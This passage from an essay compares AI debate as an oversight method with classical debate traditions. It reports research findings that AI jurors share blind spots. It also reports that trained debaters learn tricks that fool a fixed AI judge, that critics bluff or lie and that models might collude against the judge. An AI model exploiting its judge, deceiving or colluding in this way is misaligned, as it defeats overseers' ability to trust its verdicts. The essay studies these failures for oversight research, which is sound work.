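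In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that diverse juries could reduce this danger. In theory, if three jurors each misjudge one step in 10,000 and their blind spots are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about three steps in 100 million. The dishonest challenger would then usually find nothing to exploit in a calculation with a million steps.

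AI jurors' blind spots do not seem to be unrelated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly jurors' errors go together, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97. By a standard formula, *n* jurors with correlation *ρ* are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

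independent ones. At 0.95, seven jurors are worth 1.04. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent either.

Other studies also found that AI juries add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model made 83 confident errors on cases that every judge had scored. In 82 of those cases, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. When Varadarāja called for at least three judges, he assumed they would be different people.

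Medieval masters had to explain their rulings, and Kenton's judge also writes out its reasoning before each vote. Without a critic, its written evaluations became superficial during training, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500, even though the judge never changed. With a critic, the judge went carefully through the solution and the critique. A Paris master's colleagues could review his determination, but training produces far too many verdicts for people to review each one. In Kenton and colleagues' approach, people design the rules and audit the results.

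### Debaters that training can change

Plato's rulers watched candidates for decades before trusting them with dialectic, whereas AI developers can change how a debater behaves by changing what they reward. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong final answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy still peaked at about the usual level. Training had also overridden the critic's instruction to be honest. Developers can therefore shape debaters far more strongly than any teacher could, but this training rewards whatever convinces the judge.

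Training also gives a debater much more practice against a single judge. Suppose a debater stumbles on a certain trick once in 1,000 debates. A person who debates weekly for 20 years will use it about once, and may not notice why it worked. A model that goes through half a million debates will try it about 500 times, and training reinforces each success. Unlike judges in Paris or Kashmir, a frozen AI judge can't learn from being fooled. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a strongly trained model will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless a safeguard is added.

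Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained solvers on a fifth of the problems, a solver that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was smaller for a solver that learned from the judge. The researchers think the judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

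AI debate departs most from the classical traditions on whether the critic must be honest. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as this makes the solver more accurate and better behaved. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt, though a critic that attacks every solution is more like a prosecutor. Jayanta excused a teacher who lied for the sake of his pupils, but al-Ghazzali would have objected that such debates ruin the debater.

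His worry applies in practice here, because the critic and the solver are the same model. The researchers fear that a model rewarded for bad behaviour in training may behave badly elsewhere. If so, rewarding the critic for lies could affect the solver too. The researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

The protocol also needs debaters that actually oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues warn that already untrustworthy models could work together to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and rewarding each for beating the other.

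Researchers who work on AI debate compare it to courtroom practice, including attorneys, juries and cross-examination. They did not make the links to older traditions of debate in the table.

| Classical device | Purpose | AI counterpart | Evidence | Do the AI researchers draw a parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger without a thesis (Tibetan debate, vitaṇḍā) | keeps attention on one claim | critic that attacks a solver's answer | kept accuracy near its peak in training, but the critic bluffed | partly, through the terms "defender" and "challenger" |
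| Burden of proof on the defender (Islamic disputation) | stops unsupported premises from winning | prover-estimator debate | a theorem for stable arguments; very small models failed to learn it | no |
| Points of defeat (Nyāya) | punish faults that are easy to see | word limits with penalties | stopped the critic from dominating, but may cut off good criticism | no |
| Freedom to concede (vāda, al-Ghazzali) | lets a good argument end the dispute | critic that may agree | helped some judges of untrained critics; training removed the habit | no |
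| Checking one step at a time (Tibetan debate) | spares the judge the whole argument | cross-examination | a theorem for perfect debaters and an accurate judge | yes, with courts |
| Several judges (Nyāya, rabbinic courts) | offsets one judge's mistakes | juries | little gain from AI juries, whose members make the same mistakes | yes, with courts |
| Reasoned ruling (the determination) | lets others examine the verdict | judge that writes out its reasoning | more careful reasoning when a critic took part | no |
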